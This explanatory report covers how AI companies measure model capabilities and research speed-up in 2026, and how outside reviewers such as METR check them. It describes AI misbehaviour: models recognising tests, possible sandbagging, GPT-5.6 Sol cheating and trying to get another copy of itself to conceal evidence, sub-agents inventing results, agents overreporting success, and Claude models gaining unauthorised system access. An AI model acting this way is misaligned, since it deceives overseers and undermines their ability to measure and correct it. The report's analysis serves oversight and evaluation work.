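The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the supporting software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The main problem was judgement. One agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but chose one after five hours. The other tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small experiments that couldn't have shown whether the approaches worked. It then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

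Twelve of the study's co-authors had made predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. These outside estimates were reasonable about the agents' research ability but much too low about their engineering ability.

The chief executive's researchers could hand over the engineering to the model and keep the decisions for themselves, which might save them a lot of time. She might wrongly conclude that the model could soon replace them if she heard only about the engineering, or that it made no difference to the speed of research if she heard only the grades. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that AI progress may depend less on open-ended questions than on improving well-defined measures, a kind of work in which agents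 have already beaten human experts on some tasks.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this, and they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The results are therefore good evidence about what two models could do in mid-2026 with general-purpose software, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic's staff could do with an unrestricted model.

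The unspent money is another reason for caution, since an agent that stops early may be capable of more. Kirgis and colleagues mention a different research test in which someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped before its time was up. Its score would presumably have been lower without those reminders.

### Set-ups that hide what a model can do

Weak elicitation can hide most of a model's ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score measures how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so it is not simply the percentage of games solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official set-up. That set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game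 again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record of play when the record grew too long.

OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and old material was summarized instead of dropped. The model's score rose to 38.3% without further training, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The company had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its own products use the settings that produced 38.3%, so that score is probably the better guide to what customers get. If this had been a test for a dangerous ability, staff who used the first set-up would have reported about a third of what the model could do, and an attacker would have had no reason to keep those worse settings.

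*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a system's capabilities depend on its context, prompts, tools and the other systems around it. There may be a better set-up that nobody has tried, so how convincing a low score is depends on how hard the testers tried to get a higher one. A failure after one afternoon with default settings is weak evidence that the system lacks a capability, much weaker than a failure after a skilled team has spent a month trying different tools and further training.

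One reason a company overrates useful abilities and underrates dangerous ones may be that it works harder to draw out the useful ones. Product teams spend months getting better programming out of a model because customers pay for it. Nobody puts the same effort into getting the model to do something the company hopes it can't do, unless the company deliberately assigns that work.

### Models that recognise tests

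Even a well-designed test may not measure a model's actual capability if the model can tell that it is being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks they may do so more consistently than its researchers believe, and admits that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

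Suppose a model would take a forbidden action in 5% of real cases, but recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Testers will see the action in only 2% of tests. If they notice the recognition half of the time, they can discard those tests, which are 30% of the total, and their estimate rises to about 2.9%. Measuring how often the model recognises tests helps them correct the estimate, but it will still be too low if they miss some of the recognition. The error would be smaller if the model also suspected a test in some real cases and behaved well there too.

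A model that recognizes a capability test could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Anthropic considers it possible that a model could do this on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person instructed it to or by itself, for example to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Kumari's account does not show that sandbagging has distorted any of Anthropic's decisions, but it would give a safety board a misleadingly low score when the board most needs an accurate one.

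Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work inside the company. It also plans to keep evidence that doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use, such as monitoring after release. But a model that is better at recognizing its situation than researchers think may also be able to find gaps in the monitoring. Evidence gathered after release also comes too late to help a chief executive decide whether to release the model.

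Bad behaviour in a test can be reassuring. When METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told it of incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this because it showed that OpenAI could catch misbehaviour and was willing to report it. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it.

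The reasoning is sound, but it is awkward for a leader if bad results reassure her and good ones alarm her. She needs a way to tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR says that an ordinary test before release can't do this, and that outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to do it.

### Three time horizons for one model

Sometimes a score depends mostly on how the tester counts cheating. METR gives models programming tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates a 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software, the model cheated more often than any earlier public model. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts.

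| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What a leader might conclude from this number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model can do a long day's work, and existing safeguards are enough |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It can do nearly two weeks' work, and needs stronger safeguards |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | It can do nearly seven weeks' work, and the company should stop and investigate |

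Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. From the same test results, a leader could believe either that GPT-5.6 was about as capable as that earlier model or that it was more than twenty times as capable by this measure.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which suits a manager who wants to know whether the model will do a job properly. This probably understates what the model could do if it couldn't cheat, as the copied answers on SWE-Bench Pro suggest. Counting cheating as success overstates that ability, because most real work has no hidden answer to find. But that score still has some relevance to safety, where the ability to get around restrictions matters.

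Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data on several of the long tasks that were most informative to METR. The remaining tasks may also be unrepresentative. If the model cheated mainly where it was stuck, excluding those attempts makes it look too capable. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI gave it and on the general trend in AI progress, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research. It also judged that the model didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This seems sensible, but METR's estimate depended partly on OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve the text before METR published it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions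 as a result, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The chief executive should ask for all three figures and a description of what the model did when it cheated. Repeating the long tasks with the loopholes closed would also show her how many of them the model could do without cheating.

### Two scores on the same games

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 under two set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best result of 62.7% with the organisation's standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The model scored 99.9% with a second set-up, which preserves its private reasoning and condenses long histories. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first.

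With the second set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels, so a leader who saw only the 62.7% score might underestimate its ability to learn unfamiliar games. If she saw only the 99.9% score, she might think that it could learn anything a person can. ARC Prize does not claim this, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, while much real work has neither.

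In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%. TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that its own launch coverage did the same. But Sol's score came from the standard set-up, on which Astra scored about 55 points higher. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from changing how the testers ran the model.

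The set-up affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on the second set-up, well above its best result on the standard one.

The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, or this year's model with last year's, because every model faces the same conditions. The 99.9% score is better for deciding on safeguards because it is closer to what the model can do when somebody makes a serious effort. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which makes it harder for a company to show investors only the higher one and its safety board only the lower one.

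### AI agents reporting on their own work

Leaders increasingly get their information from the AI systems themselves. An agent runs an experiment and reports that it worked, and a person or another agent passes the result on. These reports are internal estimates too, and a leader needs to know how often they are wrong.

In the research study, the agents judged their own papers too favourably, though they did see some of the faults. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. But it mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything, because both papers were bad.

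The agents then responded to the criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest, but they didn't go back and try something better. They also consulted outside AI reviewing tools, and both cited the approval of the most lenient one in their final reports. This is the same selection problem as in the earlier example, where staff try three methods and report the most reassuring result. A chief executive who reads "an independent reviewer recommended acceptance" should ask what the other reviewers recommended.

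Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which an agent working under another agent invented or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent caught all five, so none reached the final papers. It had been specifically told to double-check the other agents' work, so a company that leaves out that instruction may not get the same protection.

In separate experiments, the same group found that leading models remain poor at telling their successes from their failures, even though they succeed more often. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks correctly, and claims success on those 70 and on 18 of its 30 failures. Its claims are right about 80% of the time. A newer agent completes 90 correctly, and claims success on those 90 and on 6 of its 10 failures. Its claims are right about 94% of the time, so people will reasonably trust it more and check it less. Yet it is no better at noticing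 when it has failed, since it still reports 60% of its failures as successes.

An agent's honesty can also depend on the task, so good conduct on one kind of work is weak evidence of good conduct on another. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate in METR's tests, and OpenAI reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model a research question, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result rather than inventing a positive one. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats.

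A company can measure an agent's reliability more quickly than a human employee's. The chief executive could mix a few hundred tasks with known answers into the agent's ordinary work, count how often it wrongly claims success, and discount its other claims accordingly, at least on similar tasks. She would have to repeat this with each new model, and the test tasks would have to look like real work, or the agent might recognise them and report more carefully than usual.

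## Staff surveys and the laboratories' own measures of AI speed-up

The chief executive can't work out from test scores how much a model speeds up her company's research, because that also depends on what her staff do with it. The speed-up affects when the next model will be ready, and under a policy like Anthropic's, a doubling in the pace of AI progress crosses a danger threshold. Companies have tried to measure the speed-up by surveying staff, counting code and having AI models rate the work. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 range from about 1.2 times to 8 times, mostly because they measure different things.

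### Asking the staff

In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily, and the median respondent said it doubled their output. In February 2026, staff estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700% more output, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%.

The mean of individual speed-ups can overstate how much faster a project gets done. Suppose one engineer works 8 times as fast with AI and another 1.3 times as fast. The mean is 4.65, but a project that used to need a month of work from the first and then a month from the second would finish only about 2.2 times as fast, because the second engineer still needs more than three weeks.

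In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

The last condition matters because staff use AI for some work they would otherwise have skipped. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of a study of the company's staff, reports that this was true of 27% of the work they did with Claude. Suppose an engineer uses AI to finish ten equal jobs in a week that would have taken him four weeks by hand, but he would have skipped three of them without AI. The other seven would have taken him 2.8 weeks by hand. He will report 4 if he overlooks the condition, and may report 2.8 if he reads it carefully.

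Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought through such subtleties. It cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them, and expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. It still finds the overall claim plausible.

METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends fixing the first three problems. A poll of 130 people reduces the effect of chance, but each respondent still has to compare a real week with an imagined week without AI. If they all imagine that week as slower than it would have been, they will overestimate the speed-up,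 and a larger sample won't correct the error.

### Counting code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also cited a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. Other automatic tools produced some of the rest, so people wrote less than 20% by hand.

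These shares don't measure speed. If engineers spent as long instructing Claude and checking its work as they used to spend typing, Claude could write all the code without saving them any time.

The amount of code is more informative. At Anthropic, the number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. It doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to write unnecessary code, but AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job.

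Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, looked at ten developers from METR's 2025 trial and found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (Kwa, 2026). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a rough central figure of 1.83 reduces it to about 4.4-fold.

Wordiness probably can't explain the whole rise. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. Kwa points out that AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and that the newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors.

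### From faster coding to faster progress

A large gain in coding speed produces a smaller gain in research speed because researchers do other things too. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them (40%) on code. If AI makes her coding four times faster, those 16 hours become 4 and the week's work takes 28 hours, so she works about 1.4 times as fast (40/28). Even if coding took no time, her other work would still take 24 hours, so she could never be more than 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

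Checking the AI's code also takes time. Anthropic found that as it produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck. If reviewing the AI's work takes our researcher 4 extra hours, her week's work takes 32 hours and her speed-up falls to 1.25.

She also needs computing power for her experiments, and working faster doesn't give her any more of it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has a rough formula for this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates the speed of AI research as

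(speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If everyone works 1.25 times as fast with the same computing power, research goes 1.13 times as fast. Redwood also estimates that research produces about two-thirds of AI progress, and that the other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. A fourfold gain in coding therefore makes overall progress about 1.09 times as fast (2/3 × 1.13 + 1/3).

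This example assumes that the researcher does the same work as before, only faster, but Anthropic's figures suggest that its staff don't. If they spent half their time on code and every experiment needed the same amount of it, instant coding would at most double the number of experiments, and therefore the amount of code. They produced eight times as much code, so they must be writing far more of it for each unit of other work.

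The main uncertainty is how much the extra code is worth. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so extra code has some value, but each addition is worth less than the last. Under a standard economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83, where 0.5 is the share of time spent coding before AI. The result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, the factor is between 2.33 and 2.66, and also allowing for wordiness in the code lowers it to about 2.

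| Quantity | Taking all code at face value | Allowing for routine and wordy code |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| A researcher's output | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Speed of AI research | 1.8 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Speed of overall AI progress | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

The last two rows use Redwood's formula. Researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research, which is the only measure Kwa considers, and 5.3 times as productive to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace, so the last row is closer to what the policy describes.

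Kwa's central estimate is that AI multiplies a researcher's output by 2.5, though he says some of his METR colleagues disagree. The figure could be too high if staff write code just because it has become easy or fun. At METR, he has seen people redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. The figure could also be too low, since he assumes that AI helps only with code.

He isn't reassured by a speed-up below Anthropic's threshold, because the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes, not the acceleration from a growing supply of chips. If computing power grew eightfold over two years and AI by itself came to double the pace of research, research would be going about five times as fast as at the start. A chief executive who wants to know whether her safeguards will be ready in time needs to know the total pace, not just AI's contribution.

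### What a true fourfold gain would mean

Anthropic first published the fourfold figure in April 2026, in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research complained that outsiders could not tell what it meant. Taken literally, fourfold productivity would mean that Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. That is a much stronger claim than that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long by hand. Such a speed-up would also be worth much more than having four times as many staff.

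If staff literally worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast by Redwood's formula. The post's author thought a fourfold gain very unlikely, but said that believing it would cut his median forecast of the time until coding is automated from four years to 1.3. He guessed that staff worked about 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula makes progress 1.18 times as fast.

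The formula is itself a guess. Redwood considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent on staff speed is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. With these values, a true fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. So even if the chief executive knew exactly how productive her staff were, she might not know whether the company had crossed its threshold.

Anthropic was much less worried by its own figure. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. By Redwood's formula, a 5.3-fold gain would be enough, and by a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about an eightfold gain would be. If Redwood's formula still holds for gains that large, a fortyfold gain would make progress more than five times as fast.

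Redwood offers two explanations. The first is that Anthropic may have a private model of AI research that gives much less alarming results than the public ones. If so, Redwood wants it published or shown to outside reviewers. The second is that the poll may mostly capture a general impression, so "four times" isn't really a measure of productivity. In that case, the poll would be of little use to a safety board as a warning, because staff would have to report a fortyfold gain before anyone worried.

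The vagueness of the original figure supports the second explanation. Anthropic later supplied some of what Redwood had asked for. It described the survey's method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and *When AI builds itself* gave the sample, the terms of the question and the company's view that the answers were somewhat high. Anthropic still gave no figure for how much faster overall progress had become.

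Redwood Research would rather survey employees who understand the different definitions of speed-up and are interested in forecasting than a representative sample. Their answers would be easier to interpret, but people who choose to study AI forecasting may also share views about how fast AI is progressing. A commenter on Redwood's post argues that AI also changes what a company works on. Even very fast people without AI wouldn't do the same mix of work as people with it, so no single number can fully describe the difference.

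### Having AI rate the work

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic builds the index from Slack messages and other work records, not from how fast its staff feel they work. The index rates each kind of work on a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

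Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Part of the jump from 1% to 26% may come from the cut-off between levels. A task that moves from just below AL4 to just above it counts fully toward the 26%, even if the person doing it barely notices a difference.

The index also can't be converted into a speed-up without knowing how much time each level saves. Suppose work that Claude leads takes people a tenth of the time it used to, and the tenth of the work below AL3 is no faster. The work as a whole is then 1.3 times as fast if collaboration at AL3 saves no time, and 2.2 times as fast if it halves the time.

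Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists. A model that reads "the agent fixed it" in a Slack message may treat the claim as true, even though agents often report success when they have failed. Having people check a random sample of the ratings would at least show how often they disagree with the model.

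Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether the company's coding sessions with Claude succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so a session with a mistake that nobody noticed could also count.

Anthropic also measures Claude's judgement, which matters because faster coding does not affect that part of the work. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But when Anthropic chose 127 moments at which the researcher had done well, the models' suggestions were preferred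 only about 20% of the time. A leader who saw only the first result might think that Claude had better judgement than her researchers.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or limit how much help the system may get, so OpenAI had a lot of discretion in deciding when it had met the goal.

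The company's task data show that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents that need some guidance can still be very useful, but someone has to supervise their work.

Success rates generally rose from January to July, according to an AI classifier that left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If the classifier labelled 50 of 100 tasks as successes, 20 as failures and 30 as uncertain, the reported success rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

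OpenAI also tracks research activity. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. These figures measure inputs to research rather than its output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing supply had also grown. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents did, and the company expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its activity figures.

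One of the company's more convincing pieces of evidence is that researchers posted fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help. Attendance also fell at the help sessions that several teams held, and one team stopped holding them so that it could work on other improvements. Nobody was trying to make these numbers look good, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The declines suggest that agents have removed a real bottleneck, but they don't measure how much faster research became as a result.

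### Using the staff's answers

By autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff were claiming far larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model estimated they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as without AI. This was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

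The company consistently judged its overall speed-up to be much lower. In a February podcast, chief executive Dario Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%. The April system card described it as "well short of" a doubling. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that by September the company estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5.

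| Period in 2026 | Staff's estimate of their own output | Company's estimate of the overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| February | 2 times (median) | 1.15 to 1.2 times |
| March and April | 4 times (median) | Well short of 2 times |
| Summer | About 6 times (average) | Less than 2 times |
| Autumn | About 12 times (average) | At least 1.5 times |

Both columns rise over the year, so the staff's answers seem to be a fair guide to the direction of change, though a poor guide to its size. If staff were 12 times as productive, as they reported, Redwood's formula implies that progress would be about 2.9 times as fast. METR's outside assessment put the pace in October at about twice the earlier rate. Even if AI caused all of that increase, the formula implies that staff were about 5.3 times as productive, less than half of what they reported. The gap could also mean that computing power limits research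 more than Redwood assumes.

Even the trend is rough, because Anthropic asked different groups of people in different ways. The chief executive could get a better estimate of the trend by asking the same employees the same question with each new model. If they always exaggerate by about the same factor, the exaggeration cancels out in comparisons between models. She could then ask which parts of their work had become faster and what they were now waiting for, since they can observe both directly.

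Even people with full access to a company's records can be unsure how much AI speeds up its research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat. Outsiders have even less evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

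## Outside reviews and forecasts set against the laboratories' estimates

METR has reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about danger several times since October 2025, so readers can compare the company's internal estimates with an outsider's.

| Review published | What Anthropic concluded | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low, though not negligible | Agreed, but criticised parts of the reasoning |
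| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low, though not negligible | Agreed, but criticised parts of the reasoning |
| May 2026 | The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | The risk from misaligned models is low | Agreed, but questioned the method |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research is low, and research is not yet twice as fast | Agreed about the risk, but thought the public version understated the acceleration |

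The five reviews in this table give a chief executive less reason to trust her staff's estimates than five independent reviews would, because one organisation wrote them all and relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic supplied. The question was also fairly easy. While models can't do most of what a catastrophe would require, a weak argument will lead to the same conclusion as a strong one, that the risk is low. Weaknesses in the argument matter more as the models improve.

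### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

The first two reviews were about sabotage, in which a model works against its developer on its own initiative, for example by hiding flaws in code. In 2025 Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for its current models and would also be very low for future models within a specified scope. The company gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR warned that its own practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. Reviewers who work from documents the company has chosen can find errors in its reasoning, but they will struggle to tell whether it has left out a relevant document.

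METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of the revised 3 March version, and explained how they differed. Publishing both is useful because if a reviewer points out a mistake and then publishes only a review of the corrected version, nobody else learns that the company's staff made the mistake.

METR did the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. In the updated review, it had no complaint about how the company presented the evidence. METR recommends reading the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

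The miscount probably mattered less than the size of the survey. If 16 people answer a question and none says yes, the true share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%.

METR's more serious objection was to Anthropic's overall argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR said Anthropic had not considered that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job. If AI made a company's staff three times as fast, the company would have much less time to prepare safeguards for the next model, even though it still had human researchers.

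METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Anthropic's leaders had neither when they released the model. So the staff seem to have been right about the risk without having shown it. A leader who checks only whether past estimates came true would count this estimate as a success, and might trust the same kind of argument about a more capable model.

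### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers models up to 15 July and assesses three dangers: misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic raised its rating for this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Its choice of the more cautious of two defensible ratings is some evidence that its staff don't always skew their estimates in favour of continuing.

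Neither label gives the chief executive a probability to compare with her break-even point. If a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a pause, she should pause when the risk is above 1%. Two readers could agree with the whole report and still decide differently, because one who takes "low" to mean 0.5% would continue and one who takes it to mean 2% would pause.

The most important step in Anthropic's argument is its claim that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that shows up across many situations. The company supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It describes such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each argument alone, so the combined claim is stronger than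 any of the four.

That is reasonable if the arguments don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the first three arguments leave a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, and the tests would catch 80% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. If a model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. But if misaligned models often recognise the tests, so the tests catch only 30% of them, the chance after a pass is about 7%. Anthropic lists this weakness and adds that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes.

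Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. The reviewers didn't examine the underlying data, so their agreement is evidence that the conclusion is reasonable given what Anthropic reported, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's staff reported everything relevant.

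The risk report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude's praise should carry little weight. A well-behaved model would probably approve a sound assessment, but so would a misaligned model that wanted to avoid attention, so approval hardly helps a leader tell the two apart. Specific criticism is more useful because people can check whether it is correct, whoever made it.

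The blogger thezvi had doubted the value of risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that Anthropic disclosed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming, and that he came away moderately reassured. His reassurance depends on the assumption that the company isn't silently omitting the worst.

### An incident that the company's own search missed

Outside review can improve an internal estimate before the reviewer writes anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

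Anthropic had found the three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 records of test sessions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of records. Staff noticed the missed records in August while gathering material to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

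The company then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is better evidence than the July search provided, but it doesn't rule out a fifth incident. A search that catches only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. Staff also knew about the four when they designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than an unfamiliar incident.

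Anthropic's leaders might have gone on believing there were three incidents if the company had not been preparing records for an outsider. A chief executive can easily get some of this benefit by asking her staff to assemble the raw records behind an estimate as if an outsider were about to check them.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR conducted its most thorough review inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It tried to establish whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and whether anything would soon slow progress down. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly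 for data analysis.

The evaluators got most of the data they asked for. According to the summary that Zvi quotes, this included:

- Test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks.
- Figures on training computing power and on how efficiently Anthropic used it.
- Staff numbers, and records of which people had contributed to which advances.
- Internal surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents.
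- About 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the evaluators also never tried the unreleased models and had not asked to. They therefore had to trust the company's test scores, which have the usual problems of set-up and grading.

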